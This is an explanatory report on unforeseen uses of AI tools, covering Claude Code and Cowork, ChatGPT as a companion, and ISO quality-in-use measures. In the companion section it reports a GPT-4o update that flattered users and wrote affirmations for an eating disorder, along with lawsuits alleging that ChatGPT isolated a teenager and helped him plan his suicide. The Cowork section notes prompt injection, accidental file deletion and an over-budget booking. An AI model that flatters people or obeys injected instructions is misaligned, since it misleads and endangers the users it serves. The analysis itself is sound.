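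Companies can also change a system prompt at any time. In July 2025, xAI added and removed several instructions for its chatbot Grok within a week, including one about making politically incorrect claims. xAI had published these instructions, so outsiders could follow the changes. When a prompt is hidden, people may think a model can't do something that the company has only told it not to do, and give up on a use that would have worked elsewhere.

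A chatbot's memory can be another hidden influence. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memories of its users. Fewer than 5% followed a direct command from the user, although OpenAI's help page told users they controlled what ChatGPT remembered. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), which found 2,050 saved memories in conversations donated by users, explains that ChatGPT saves information it predicts will be useful later. These results don't show that users object to the memories, but someone who doesn't know what the chatbot has saved can't tell whether a colleague would get the same answer to the same prompt.

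Exposing intentions would help when a chatbot refuses a request. If an assistant declined to judge who had written the essays, the instructor would need to know why. Removing students' names might solve the problem if the reason was privacy, but not if the assistant could not judge authorship reliably. In that case, the instructor would do better to ask students for their drafts.

Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people and found that they overwhelmingly wanted system prompts to be more transparent. Companies have some good reasons to keep the prompts secret, such as making safety measures harder to get around. Dix's principle assumes that users will respect a rule's purpose once they know it, but some users of a public chatbot will not. A company could still explain the purpose of most rules without publishing their exact wording.

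Visibility is harder to provide. Phones have signal bars because they can measure signal strength, but a chatbot's makers cannot measure its reliability at a task they have never thought of. They could at least show what it used to produce an answer. If the instructor had seen that the assistant had used only the essays themselves, its verdict would have looked much more like a guess.

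## Claude Code: a coding tool used for other work

Claude Code is an AI agent that Anthropic built for programmers. When people started using it for tax returns, spreadsheets and tomato plants, the company built a second product for them, in effect following Dix's advice to learn from appropriation. Most of what is known about this comes from Anthropic and its staff.

### From the terminal to Cowork

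Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote the first version soon after joining Anthropic in September 2024. It ran in a terminal, a window where people type commands, because that was the easiest thing to build. In *Head of Claude Code* (Lenny's Podcast, 2026), he recalled giving the model a tool for running commands and asking it what music he was listening to. The model wrote a small program to find out.

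Anthropic released Claude Code to the public in February 2025. Around May, Cherny found one of the company's data scientists using it to analyse data, and a week later the other data scientists were doing the same. He later told Ryan, in *Boris Cherny (Creator of Claude Code) On How His Career Grew*, that half of Anthropic's sales team used it too, and that "this is not how we designed it".

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* that people outside the company with no programming background used Claude Code to book theatre tickets, file taxes and monitor tomato plants. Cherny also mentions people who analysed their genome or an MRI scan, and someone who recovered wedding photos from a corrupted hard drive.

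It is hard to tell how unforeseen these uses were without a list of intended uses written before the release. Anthropic expected programmers to use the tool for coding, but Cherny's question about music had already shown that it could do other things. Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, calls Claude Code a general agent disguised as a developer tool, because it can help with almost anything that code or typed commands can do. The new uses relied on the same abilities as coding, such as reading files and running programs, so they are better evidence of the tool's quality than propping a door open with a textbook is of the textbook's quality.

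On 12 January 2026 Anthropic launched Cowork, a version of Claude Code for people who do not program. According to *Cowork* (2026), the user chooses a folder where Claude can read, edit and create files. Claude plans each task, works through the steps and keeps the user informed. Cowork runs Claude Code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps it away from the user's other files. Cherny's team spent some months trying other designs, then built this one in about ten days, using Claude Code to write the code.

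Willison tested Cowork on launch day by asking which of his unfinished blog posts were closest to ready. It found 46 recent drafts, ran 44 web searches to see which he had already published, and recommended three. Willison thought this was a good answer, although one of the three was a guide that had already appeared elsewhere and was never meant for the blog.

At first only subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month could use Cowork (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*). Anthropic opened it to a cheaper plan on 16 January, to organisations on 23 January and to Windows users on 10 February. On 7 July it reached phones and the web, so a task could continue after the user closed their laptop (Stan, 2026, *Claude Cowork comes to web and mobile*). In September, Anthropic announced that Cowork and the ordinary chatbot would become a single product for individual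 subscribers (*Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*). It extended this to large organisations on 23 October (Anthropic, 2026, *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise*).

### Latent demand

Cherny attributes Cowork to latent demand, which he considers the most important principle in product design. The principle is to build a product that people can "hack" or misuse a little, watch how they use it in ways it wasn't designed for, and then build something that makes those uses easier.

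His main example comes from Facebook, where he used to work. Around 2016, he says, 40% of posts in Facebook groups were about buying and selling, although nobody had designed groups for commerce. Facebook first made special groups for this, and then Marketplace. Facebook Dating began with a similar observation, that about 60% of profile views were of people of the opposite gender who were not the viewer's friends.

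The Marketplace example is more convincing, because people who post a sofa for sale are plainly trying to sell it. People's reasons for looking at a stranger's profile are less clear. If gender made no difference, and there were as many men as women, opposite-gender strangers would account for at most about half of views. The 60% figure therefore suggests that gender mattered, but people may be curious about strangers without wanting the site to arrange a date.

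Some early users of Claude Code wrote notes for themselves in text files and had the model read them, so Anthropic made such instruction files a standard feature. Others kept asking Claude to think through an idea without writing any code. Cherny noticed these requests one Sunday night while reading users' comments, and spent half an hour building a planning mode. It only added a sentence to the prompt telling the model not to code, and he released it the next morning.

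This was a good bet, since users had said what they wanted and a wrong guess would have wasted half an hour. Latent demand is harder to judge as a general principle. Cherny told Ryan that every successful Facebook product has an element of it, but to know whether it predicts success, we would also need to count the products that companies built on observed misuse and then abandoned.

Cherny also holds that a company can never get people to do something they do not already do. Claude Code does not fit this principle well. When it came out, programmers mostly used AI to autocomplete their code, and Cherny says it took many months for everyone to understand what the new tool was. He had built it for the models he expected six months later, so nobody's behaviour at the time could have shown that it would work. The principle could still fit if it covered goals as broad as wanting to get code written,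 but then almost any useful product would satisfy it.

Which users the company observes also matters. Willison reports that Anthropic gives new Claude Code features to its employees first and releases only those they keep using. This filters out bad ideas with little effort. However, Anthropic screens even its non-technical recruits for technical skill, so it could reject a feature that would mainly help beginners.

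### How people customise a coding agent

*A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) lists eight ways to configure coding agents. Four of them cover most of what people want to change, and the instructor who writes quizzes could use them all:

| Means | How it works | What the instructor might do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | The agent loads a text file at the start of each session | Describe the department's quiz format |
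| Skill | The agent draws on a reusable package of knowledge or steps | Set out how to turn lecture notes into a quiz |
| Hook | A script runs at a fixed point in the agent's work | Check that each finished quiz has an answer key |
| MCP connection | The agent reaches an outside tool or data source through a standard called the Model Context Protocol | Look up the course timetable |

The other four are saved prompts that the user can trigger with a shortcut, specialised helper agents, system-level rules, and settings files. An agent may overlook a written instruction to include an answer key, but a hook that checks for one will run every time.

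Programmers can store any of these files with a project's code, so that everyone working on the project gets them. In early 2026 Cherny's personal instruction file had only two lines, both about getting colleagues to approve his changes quickly. The rest of his instructions were in a shared file that the whole team edited several times a week. When he saw a preventable mistake in a colleague's code, he would ask Claude to add a rule against it to that file. People at Project Athena had to find and copy a colleague's settings, but a rule added to this shared file reaches the whole team automatically, even if it is a bad one.

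*Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined 2,853 code repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to see which of these customisation methods people used with five coding tools. Instruction files were common, but hooks, MCP connections and skills containing scripts were rare. Most skills were just structured text. Projects using Claude Code used the broadest range of methods, while those using GitHub Copilot rarely went beyond instruction files. As with WordPerfect, ease probably explains much of this, since people can write an instruction file in a few sentences but have to write a program for a hook. The figures describe projects rather than people, and leave out whatever programmers keep on their own computers. They also predate most of Cowork's history, so they don't show how many non-programmers customise their agents.

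It is also unclear whether instruction files help. *Agentic Agile-V* (2026), summarising the research so far, cites one study that associated them with faster work and shorter output, and another that found they can make an agent fail more often and cost more to run when they impose unnecessary requirements. Cherny advises anyone whose file has grown too long to delete it and restore instructions only when the model goes wrong. He expects people to need fewer instructions with each new model. Anthropic recently cut its own instructions to Claude Code, by 80% according to Willison. An instruction file can therefore shrink because the tool has improved.

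Some users customised Claude Code to keep it as it was, as some had at Athena. When Anthropic stopped displaying the details of each file the agent read, users complained, and the company added a setting to bring the details back. Some still disliked the result, so the team kept revising it.

Cowork offers simpler versions of the same tools. Since February 2026, users have been able to write one set of instructions for all their work and others that apply only in a particular folder. They can change any of these instructions by asking in the chat. The instructor could have separate rules for each course without seeing a configuration file.

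### What people do with Cowork

Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) analysed 1.2 million sessions from 11 to 31 May, drawn from more than 600,000 organisations. An automated system sorted the sessions into 20 categories of work, and no person read them. These were the largest categories:

| Category | Share of sampled sessions |
|---|---|
| Business process and operations | 33.4% |
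| Content creation and copywriting | 16.4% |
| Software development | 8.7% |
| DevOps and infrastructure (running software systems) | 7.0% |
| Research and intelligence | 6.4% |
| Data analysis and business intelligence | 5.8% |
| Document processing and extraction | 4.1% |
| Sales and revenue operations | 4.0% |

The top two categories make up about half of the sample. Anthropic calls them "the work around the work", meaning tasks such as status reports and slide decks that are part of many jobs but rarely anyone's main responsibility.

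The data do not establish that last point, because the system classified the work without knowing the person's job. Reconciling spreadsheets, for example, may be a distraction for a lawyer but central to an accountant's job. Finance, marketing and human resources had no categories of their own, and Anthropic acknowledges that this probably inflated the share for business operations. The half may therefore include a good deal of people's main work.

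Anthropic collected sessions only up to a fixed number per hour, so busy hours are underrepresented. If Cowork is busiest during office hours, the true share of office work is probably somewhat higher than the table suggests. The sample also contains at most about two sessions per organisation on average, so it covers many organisations but cannot show whether people came back. Anthropic started the sample on 11 May because the shares had shifted around then, apparently after a change in how the system labelled sessions. The percentages depend on these labels as well as on what users do.

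Most of these uses were predictable by May. Anthropic's launch post in January had suggested sorting files, making a spreadsheet of expenses and drafting a report from notes. Software development and infrastructure made up almost 16% of sessions, which is more surprising in a product meant for everything except coding. Some of these users may have been programmers who preferred the friendlier interface, and others may have never programmed before, but the categories don't separate the two groups.

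App reviews give a less controlled view of what people do with AI. AlMulla, Assi and Hassan (2025), in *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps*, used a language model to sort 1,035,342 reviews of 171 apps by topic, and read 762 of them closely. They identified the versatility of AI as one of three main opportunities, alongside creative collaboration and help with accessibility and wellbeing. Because reviewers choose what to write about, they can mention uses they discovered by experimenting, which a fixed list of work categories would miss. They can also report failures, as did one user who complained that a photo app had made a dark-skinned friend look white and that five attempts had not fixed it. But reviewers are not typical users, so reviews cannot show what share of all use comes from experiments.

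### Do the new uses show that Claude Code succeeded?

Cherny describes people "jumping through hoops" to use a terminal for things other than coding, and takes this as a strong sign that they wanted a better product. Their effort is also evidence that Claude Code was valuable to them. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, he mentions someone who installed a terminal just to do their tax returns. Tax software already existed, so this person had alternatives to Claude Code, although they may have wanted to avoid paying for another program.

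Cherny says that Cowork was an immediate hit, much more so than Claude Code had been. This suggests that the demand was real and the terminal was an obstacle, since an easier version might have attracted little interest if people had put up with the terminal only out of curiosity. But he gave no figures for how many people kept using Cowork. Later figures will be harder to interpret because, since the merger, people can use Cowork's abilities without choosing a separate product.

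The anecdotes are weaker evidence than they first appear, because Cherny has an interest in telling them and people seldom post about an agent's failures. Most of the stories also leave out whether the result was good. Someone can see whether their wedding photos were recovered, but a mistake in a tax return may not come to light until an audit, and someone without medical training may never notice a mistake in the analysis of an MRI scan. Like the instructor with the essays, users may be satisfied with such results only because they cannot check them. An evaluator should therefore give much more weight to new uses whose results the user can verify.

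### Doubts about Cowork

Early critics doubted that Cowork suited anyone particularly well. The newsletter essay *Cowork* suggested that experts might as well use Claude Code directly, and quoted early testers who liked the concept but found the interface "janky". It also listed missing features, such as memory and phone access. Anthropic has since fixed some of these problems, so they were mostly signs of a hurried release.

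*Why Cowork can't work* makes a more lasting objection. It argues that Claude Code succeeds partly because nobody minds how code is written as long as it runs, whereas readers will judge a person whose email or presentation sounds like a chatbot. Success in coding might therefore not carry over to office work. The objection applies mainly to writing meant for other people, and the essay accepts that Cowork is probably good at individual projects such as tidying files. Anthropic's figures show that people use Cowork for writing, but not how much they rewrite before sending or what their readers think.

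The most serious doubts concern safety. Anthropic warned at launch that Claude could delete files if instructed to, and might misinterpret an instruction. Nolan reports that Anthropic soon added protection against deletion because a user had accidentally lost files. The virtual machine does not prevent such accidents, since the agent must be able to change files in the folder it is working on. Cherny had a milder problem when he had Cowork book eight flights and five hotels. The bookings were correct except for one hotel that cost about $5,000 a night, far over his budget. He noticed and told it to rebook, but a less attentive traveller could have received a large bill.

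An agent can also come across instructions hidden in a web page or document, and might follow them and send the user's data to a stranger. This attack is called prompt injection. Anthropic has built defences but does not guarantee that they will always work. Its help page advised users to monitor Claude for suspicious actions, which Willison thought was unfair to ask of people who do not program. However, he thought Cowork was safer in one respect than his own habit of running Claude Code with its permission checks turned off, because Cowork restricts the agent to chosen folders by default.

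These individual incidents and warnings do not show how often Cowork causes harm, but they do show that an unplanned use can go against the precautions a tool's makers recommend. On the same help page, Anthropic told users to avoid giving Cowork access to sensitive files such as financial documents, yet tax returns were among the uses that had led the company to build it.

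## ChatGPT as a companion: benefits and harms of an unforeseen use

People who turn to ChatGPT for company or emotional support want the conversation itself. Unlike people who did their tax returns with Claude Code, they have no finished work to check afterwards. Some of them use ChatGPT heavily, adjust it carefully and protest when it changes. By Dix's reasoning, they have made the tool their own, so companionship is a good test of whether appropriation means a tool has succeeded.

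OpenAI did not plan for people to use ChatGPT as a companion. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI wrote that people had started asking ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" far more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. The company already had researchers working on emotional reliance, so some people there had foreseen companionship as a risk, but their work was not yet part of the checks before a release.

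### A flattering update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of honesty. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which it wrote. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

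Part of the cause was how OpenAI used feedback. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose training scores two answers for quality and for how much users like them, each from 0 to 1:

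| Answer | Quality | User rating | Score if quality counts for 80% | Score if quality counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

The flattering answer gets the higher score when quality counts for less than about 57% of it, so a model can end up flattering people without anyone deciding that it should.

OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision. OpenAI also expected the change to be subtle and so did not announce it, which left users without the warning that Microsoft's guideline 18 recommends.

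In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people soon find tiresome, but much less when someone comes to depend on it, because that person may remain satisfied for months.

### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. It reversed the decision within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It used their feedback to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

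OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This figure understates how many people liked the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers, so most users could not choose it. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and if that many used it in a day, 0.1% would be half a million.

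Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users responded by building their own versions of GPT-4o. The model was still available at the time through OpenAI's API, which lets developers connect their own programs to it. Building a chat program to keep a companion is about as thorough as customisation gets, but these users, like most of the Athena staff who received a new window manager, were trying to keep what they already had.

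Users who accepted the official replacement, GPT-5.1, soon lost that too when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 11 March, 26 days after GPT-4o (OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

### How common companionship is

The protests came from a minority. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, a team of OpenAI staff and academic economists, used automated classifiers to sort by topic about 1.1 million consumer-plan conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% were games and role play.

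ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by the end of that period, so 1.9% would be roughly 340 million a week. The classifiers assigned each message to a topic, which does not always show why the person was writing. For example, if someone chats about recipes every evening because they are lonely, their messages would be counted under cooking.

OpenAI gave a narrower figure in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be 1.2 million people. The estimate depends heavily on the threshold OpenAI chose, and it counts signs in the text, so it would miss attached users who never mention it.

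These numbers help explain why the A/B test did not detect the problem. A test on 10,000 users would include about 15 people with such signs, and even severe harm to all 15 would barely change the average rating.

### Evidence of benefit

Users give plausible reasons for valuing these conversations. A psychologist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez described people who practise social skills with a chatbot or use it like a journal to keep track of their thoughts. One user quoted in Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* missed GPT-4o's "depth" and "emotional resonance". People know whether a conversation comforted them, so their accounts are good evidence of that, but weaker evidence of the effect over a year, because nobody can observe how their year would have gone without the chatbot.

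Experiments confirm a short-term benefit. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uğuralp et al., 2024) found that talking to a chatbot made people feel less lonely, about as much as talking to another person did and more than watching YouTube videos did. Loneliness also fell over a week of use. However, a week is too short to show whether people start to neglect their friends, and unlike ChatGPT, the chatbot was designed for companionship.

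### The four-week trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer trial of ChatGPT itself, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. This made nine groups of about 109 people each. Participants sent more than 300,000 messages in total. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

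The assigned conditions had modest and somewhat inconsistent effects. Compared with a free choice of topic, personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence. Voice seemed better than text at first, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. The clearest pattern was that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less.

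That pattern does not show that heavy use caused the harm, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to heavy or light use. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it. Participants averaged only a little over five minutes a day, far less than someone who confides in it for hours.

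The correlation is useful for measurement even though it doesn't establish a cause. A product team that ranked these participants by time spent would have put many of the loneliest near the top, and might have mistaken them for its most satisfied customers. In a companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues analysed over 3 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. They found that a small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Averages across all users are therefore a poor measure of companionship.

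### The lawsuits

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in California. According to their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it. They allege that it drew him away from his family and helped him plan his death. Seven more suits followed in November, alleging suicides and delusions among other users. These suits describe severe alleged harm that an average over millions of users would conceal, but they cannot show how often such harm occurs, because they contain allegations and lawyers choose the most serious cases.

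OpenAI denied responsibility and, in its reply to the parents' complaint, attributed the harm partly to the boy's misuse and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. Dix holds that a use the designers did not foresee can be to a product's credit, but OpenAI cited such a use in its legal defence. Whatever the courts decide, an evaluator who credits a product for unplanned benefits should also count unplanned harms against it.

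### What users can change

ChatGPT offers several kinds of customisation. Users can write custom instructions that apply to every conversation, choose a base style such as "Friendly", and adjust the assistant's warmth and enthusiasm. They can also build a "GPT", a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions, and share it with others.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, sets limits on all of these. It gives each rule a level of authority. The examples below come from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version of October that year:

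| Level | Who can override the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | Do not undermine the user's relationships with other people |
| System | OpenAI | Use only the preset voice |
| Developer | OpenAI and developers | Give information on medical and legal matters, without definitive advice |
| User | The same, and users who ask explicitly | Do not lie; take an objective point of view |
| Guideline | The same, and users whose wishes are clear from context | Avoid swearing |

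OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the levels stayed essentially the same. Most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

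The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also distinguishes customisation from personalisation. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026) explains that the model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, and that preferences it infers from earlier chats must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. For example, if someone asks for sympathy after a bad day, the model should not conclude that they want sympathy instead of criticism from then on.

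Under the 2025 rules, a user who makes a GPT can have a developer's authority, which ranks above that of the people who talk to it. Someone who uses a stranger's companion GPT may therefore be talking to a chatbot whose instructions they cannot see or overrule. By contrast, people at Project Athena who copied a colleague's settings could open the file and read them.

### Where warmth conflicts with honesty

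Training a model to be warm seems to make it less reliable, although a friendly tone need not make an answer less honest. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. The warm versions made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often on tasks such as answering medical questions. They were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. The size of the effect may not carry over to a warmth setting in ChatGPT, which may work differently from this retraining, or to newer models, which may be less affected.

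People who use ChatGPT as a companion probably encounter sycophancy more than other users do. Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic analysis that found its Claude models were sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, though the rate was generally lower. In such conversations, a user often gives only one side of a quarrel, and the model has no other information it could use to disagree.

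Under the 2026 version of OpenAI's rules, the model should adapt its style to people's preferences, and users can explicitly ask it to argue from a particular perspective. But it should not adopt that perspective just because it thinks they want to hear it (Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026)). This rules out much of what the April 2025 update did, since few users had asked for flattery.

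Explicit requests are harder. Suppose a user gives the standing instruction "always support my decisions", then describes a plan to stop talking to all their friends. Under the 2025 rules, the model should stay warm but ask whether the user has told their friends how they feel. The rule against undermining human relationships is at root level, so the user's instruction cannot override it. If the user instead plans to put their savings into a doubtful business, the relevant rule is the one against misleading people. That rule is only at user level, so an explicit instruction can override it.

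In another passage of the same document, OpenAI seems to close this gap. It promises that customisation in its own products, including ChatGPT, will never override any rule above the guideline level. Read literally, this would mean that no ChatGPT user could override the rules on honesty, which would contradict the statement that users can override user-level rules. OpenAI may have meant customisation by others, such as the makers of GPTs, but the wording leaves users unsure how much their own instructions can change.

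The rules describe what OpenAI is aiming for, and the company says that its models do not yet fully follow them. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow such rules, points out that the sycophantic update broke a rule already in the document. So an evaluator has to test how a customised assistant behaves over many conversations.

### Is it paternalistic to interfere?

Adults often choose things that may be bad for them, and many people would resent a company that decided they were too fond of a chatbot. OpenAI partly agrees, and wrote in January 2026 that it wanted to treat "adults like adults". To avoid being paternalistic, its 2025 rules place as many instructions as possible at the guideline level. The 2026 rules warn against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but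 the user decides whether to send it.

A commenter on *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a post about such safeguards, adds that discouraging attachment is hardest on people who have no other relationships. Without a chatbot, they may have nobody. Taking away a companion can also do harm. The psychologist in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article compared it to losing a friend and said that some users were losing a support system they relied on. Even if their dependence was unhealthy, removing the model within two weeks was not necessarily good for them.

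The objection is much weaker as a defence of flattery. A person can choose freely only if they know roughly what they are choosing, and a sycophantic assistant gives them false information about their own plans. Users also did not choose the April update, which OpenAI released without announcing it. Moreover, a company that profits from its customers' attachment is not a neutral defender of their freedom. The writer Jasmine Sun, quoted by Futurism, argued that people want self-destructive things and that companies like OpenAI have strong incentives to provide them.

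On balance, there is a strong case for letting adults use ChatGPT as a companion and make it as warm as they like, but a poor one for letting it mislead them unless they have knowingly asked for something like fiction or role play. Teenagers and people in a crisis need firmer limits, because their ability to make such a choice is in doubt. An evaluator can respect an adult's choice without treating it as proof of benefit, just as one can respect a decision to smoke without recording smoking as good for the smoker.

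### Two users with the same log

Two hypothetical users each talk to ChatGPT for 90 minutes every evening. Both have written twenty custom instructions, turned the warmth up, built a GPT with a name and a history, and joined the protests over GPT-4o. One is shy and uses the conversations to rehearse difficult talks with colleagues and relatives, and now sees more of them. The other has stopped answering friends' messages because ChatGPT is easier company.

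A usage log would show the same heavy use and thorough customisation for both people. A satisfaction survey might not distinguish them either, since the second person may be content. Checking the product against Zhu and colleagues' principle on dependency would not distinguish them, because both use the same features.

The difference lies outside the product, in whether they see other people more or less than before and whether they could manage if it disappeared for a week. The second person's friends, who are not users, might be the first to notice. In Dix's examples of subversion, such as the two-ring trick on the payphone, someone other than the user lost out, but here the user may lose out and may not know it.

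## Existing measures: ISO flexibility and appropriation questionnaires

Standards bodies and researchers had ways to measure how well software works for uses that nobody planned long before ChatGPT. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish a family of software quality standards, which buyers can write into contracts and testers can use to plan evaluations. The standards share the title *Systems and software engineering*, so people tell them apart by number.

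### Flexibility in the 2011 standard

The 2011 edition of ISO/IEC 25010 defined "quality in use" as how well particular people can use a product to reach their goals in a particular context. *In use qualities from ISO/IEC 25010* lists its five characteristics: effectiveness, efficiency, satisfaction, freedom from risk and context coverage. Context coverage has two parts, context completeness and flexibility. Context completeness is how well the product works in all the contexts its makers specified, for example on a small screen with a slow connection. Flexibility is how well it works in contexts beyond those.

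According to a note to the definition, flexibility lets products take account of circumstances, opportunities and preferences that may not have been anticipated. Dix gives similar reasons for designing for appropriation, but under the standard an unplanned use counts as a success only if the product also does well on the other four characteristics in the new context.

ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2015), a draft of the companion standard 25022 on measuring quality in use, clarifies that the product must reach "acceptable levels" of all four. It doesn't specify these levels, because they depend on the product and its users. Evaluators have to choose the levels themselves and define precisely how they measure each one. In this draft, a context includes the users, their tasks and equipment, and their physical and social surroundings, so a new group of users can create a new context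 even if the task stays the same.

The published version, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2016), has a group of measures for flexibility and an annex of examples. Jaradat (2024), in *Implementation of ISO/IEC 25022*, counts 36 measures in the standard altogether and cites research that describes their formulas as linear, such as *X* = *A*/*B*. A flexibility measure of this form could be

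flexibility = unspecified contexts where the product is acceptable / unspecified contexts tested.

Suppose a company built an assistant for writing quizzes and answering questions about a course. An evaluator tests it on five other jobs, with these invented results:

| Unspecified job | Effective | Efficient | Satisfying | Acceptable risk | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a staff meeting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
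| Planning a field trip | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Translating a notice for exchange students | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calculating final grades | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judging whether AI wrote an essay | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Flexibility is 3/5, or 0.6. It would have been 5/5 if the evaluator had only asked users whether they were satisfied. The definition therefore distinguishes the instructor's mistake from the useful new jobs, whereas a count of unforeseen uses would not. But checking whether the assistant's verdicts on essays are right takes much more work than counting.

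The ratio also depends on which contexts the evaluator tests. If the evaluator added five more kinds of meeting that the assistant summarises well, the ratio would rise to 8/10 without any change to the product. The ratio also gives every context equal weight. If judging essays made up 70% of unplanned use, most of that use would be unacceptable, but flexibility would still be 0.6.

Improving the product can even lower its flexibility score, just as it can lower a count of onCue's unforeseen uses. If the makers adopt meeting summaries as an intended use, that job comes off the list and flexibility falls to 2/4. Reporting context completeness alongside flexibility would help, because context completeness would include the newly adopted job.

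Evaluators seem to have rarely measured flexibility. Jaradat's guide to applying the standard covers effectiveness, efficiency, satisfaction and economic risk. Two evaluations that Jaradat reviews, one of digital wallets and one of a personnel system, also left out context coverage. One likely reason is that testers can find the specified contexts in a product's requirements but have to discover or invent the unspecified ones.

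### What changed in 2023

In 2023 ISO and IEC moved quality in use to a separate standard, 25019. The new model, in ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), has three characteristics instead of five: beneficialness, freedom from risk and acceptability. Context coverage is no longer a characteristic, but evaluators must now specify the context of use before they start, and again if the product is meant for a different context.

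Evaluators can still fully evaluate an unplanned use under this model, but only after somebody has noticed and recorded it. Mondal and Bhardwaj's method of measuring changes in people's abilities has the same limitation. An advantage of the model is that each new use gets its own results instead of being combined with others into a ratio. However, evaluators no longer have a standard way to express how well a product handles new uses in general.

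The standards still use the word "flexibility", but with a different meaning. In the new edition of 25010, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), it replaces "portability" as a characteristic of the product itself. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), a draft of standard 25023 on measuring product quality, describes it as the capability to adapt to changes in requirements, contexts of use or the system's environment. The draft's measures are mostly about whether the product can be installed, run on different equipment, handle more work or replace another product, even though the description sounds close to the old meaning.

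One of these measures is 1 − *A*/*B*, where *B* is the number of functions tested in users' real working environments and *A* is the number that failed. If 3 of 40 functions fail, the product scores 0.925. It could get this score even if it were no good for a job its designers had not considered. Anyone who cites "ISO flexibility" as a measure of appropriation therefore needs to say which edition they mean.

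A note to the 2023 edition's definition of "user assistance" retains some of the older idea. The note covers contexts beyond those first specified, including a user who changes their goal, and recommends repeated rounds of evaluation and new requirements, similar to Carroll's cycle of design and use.

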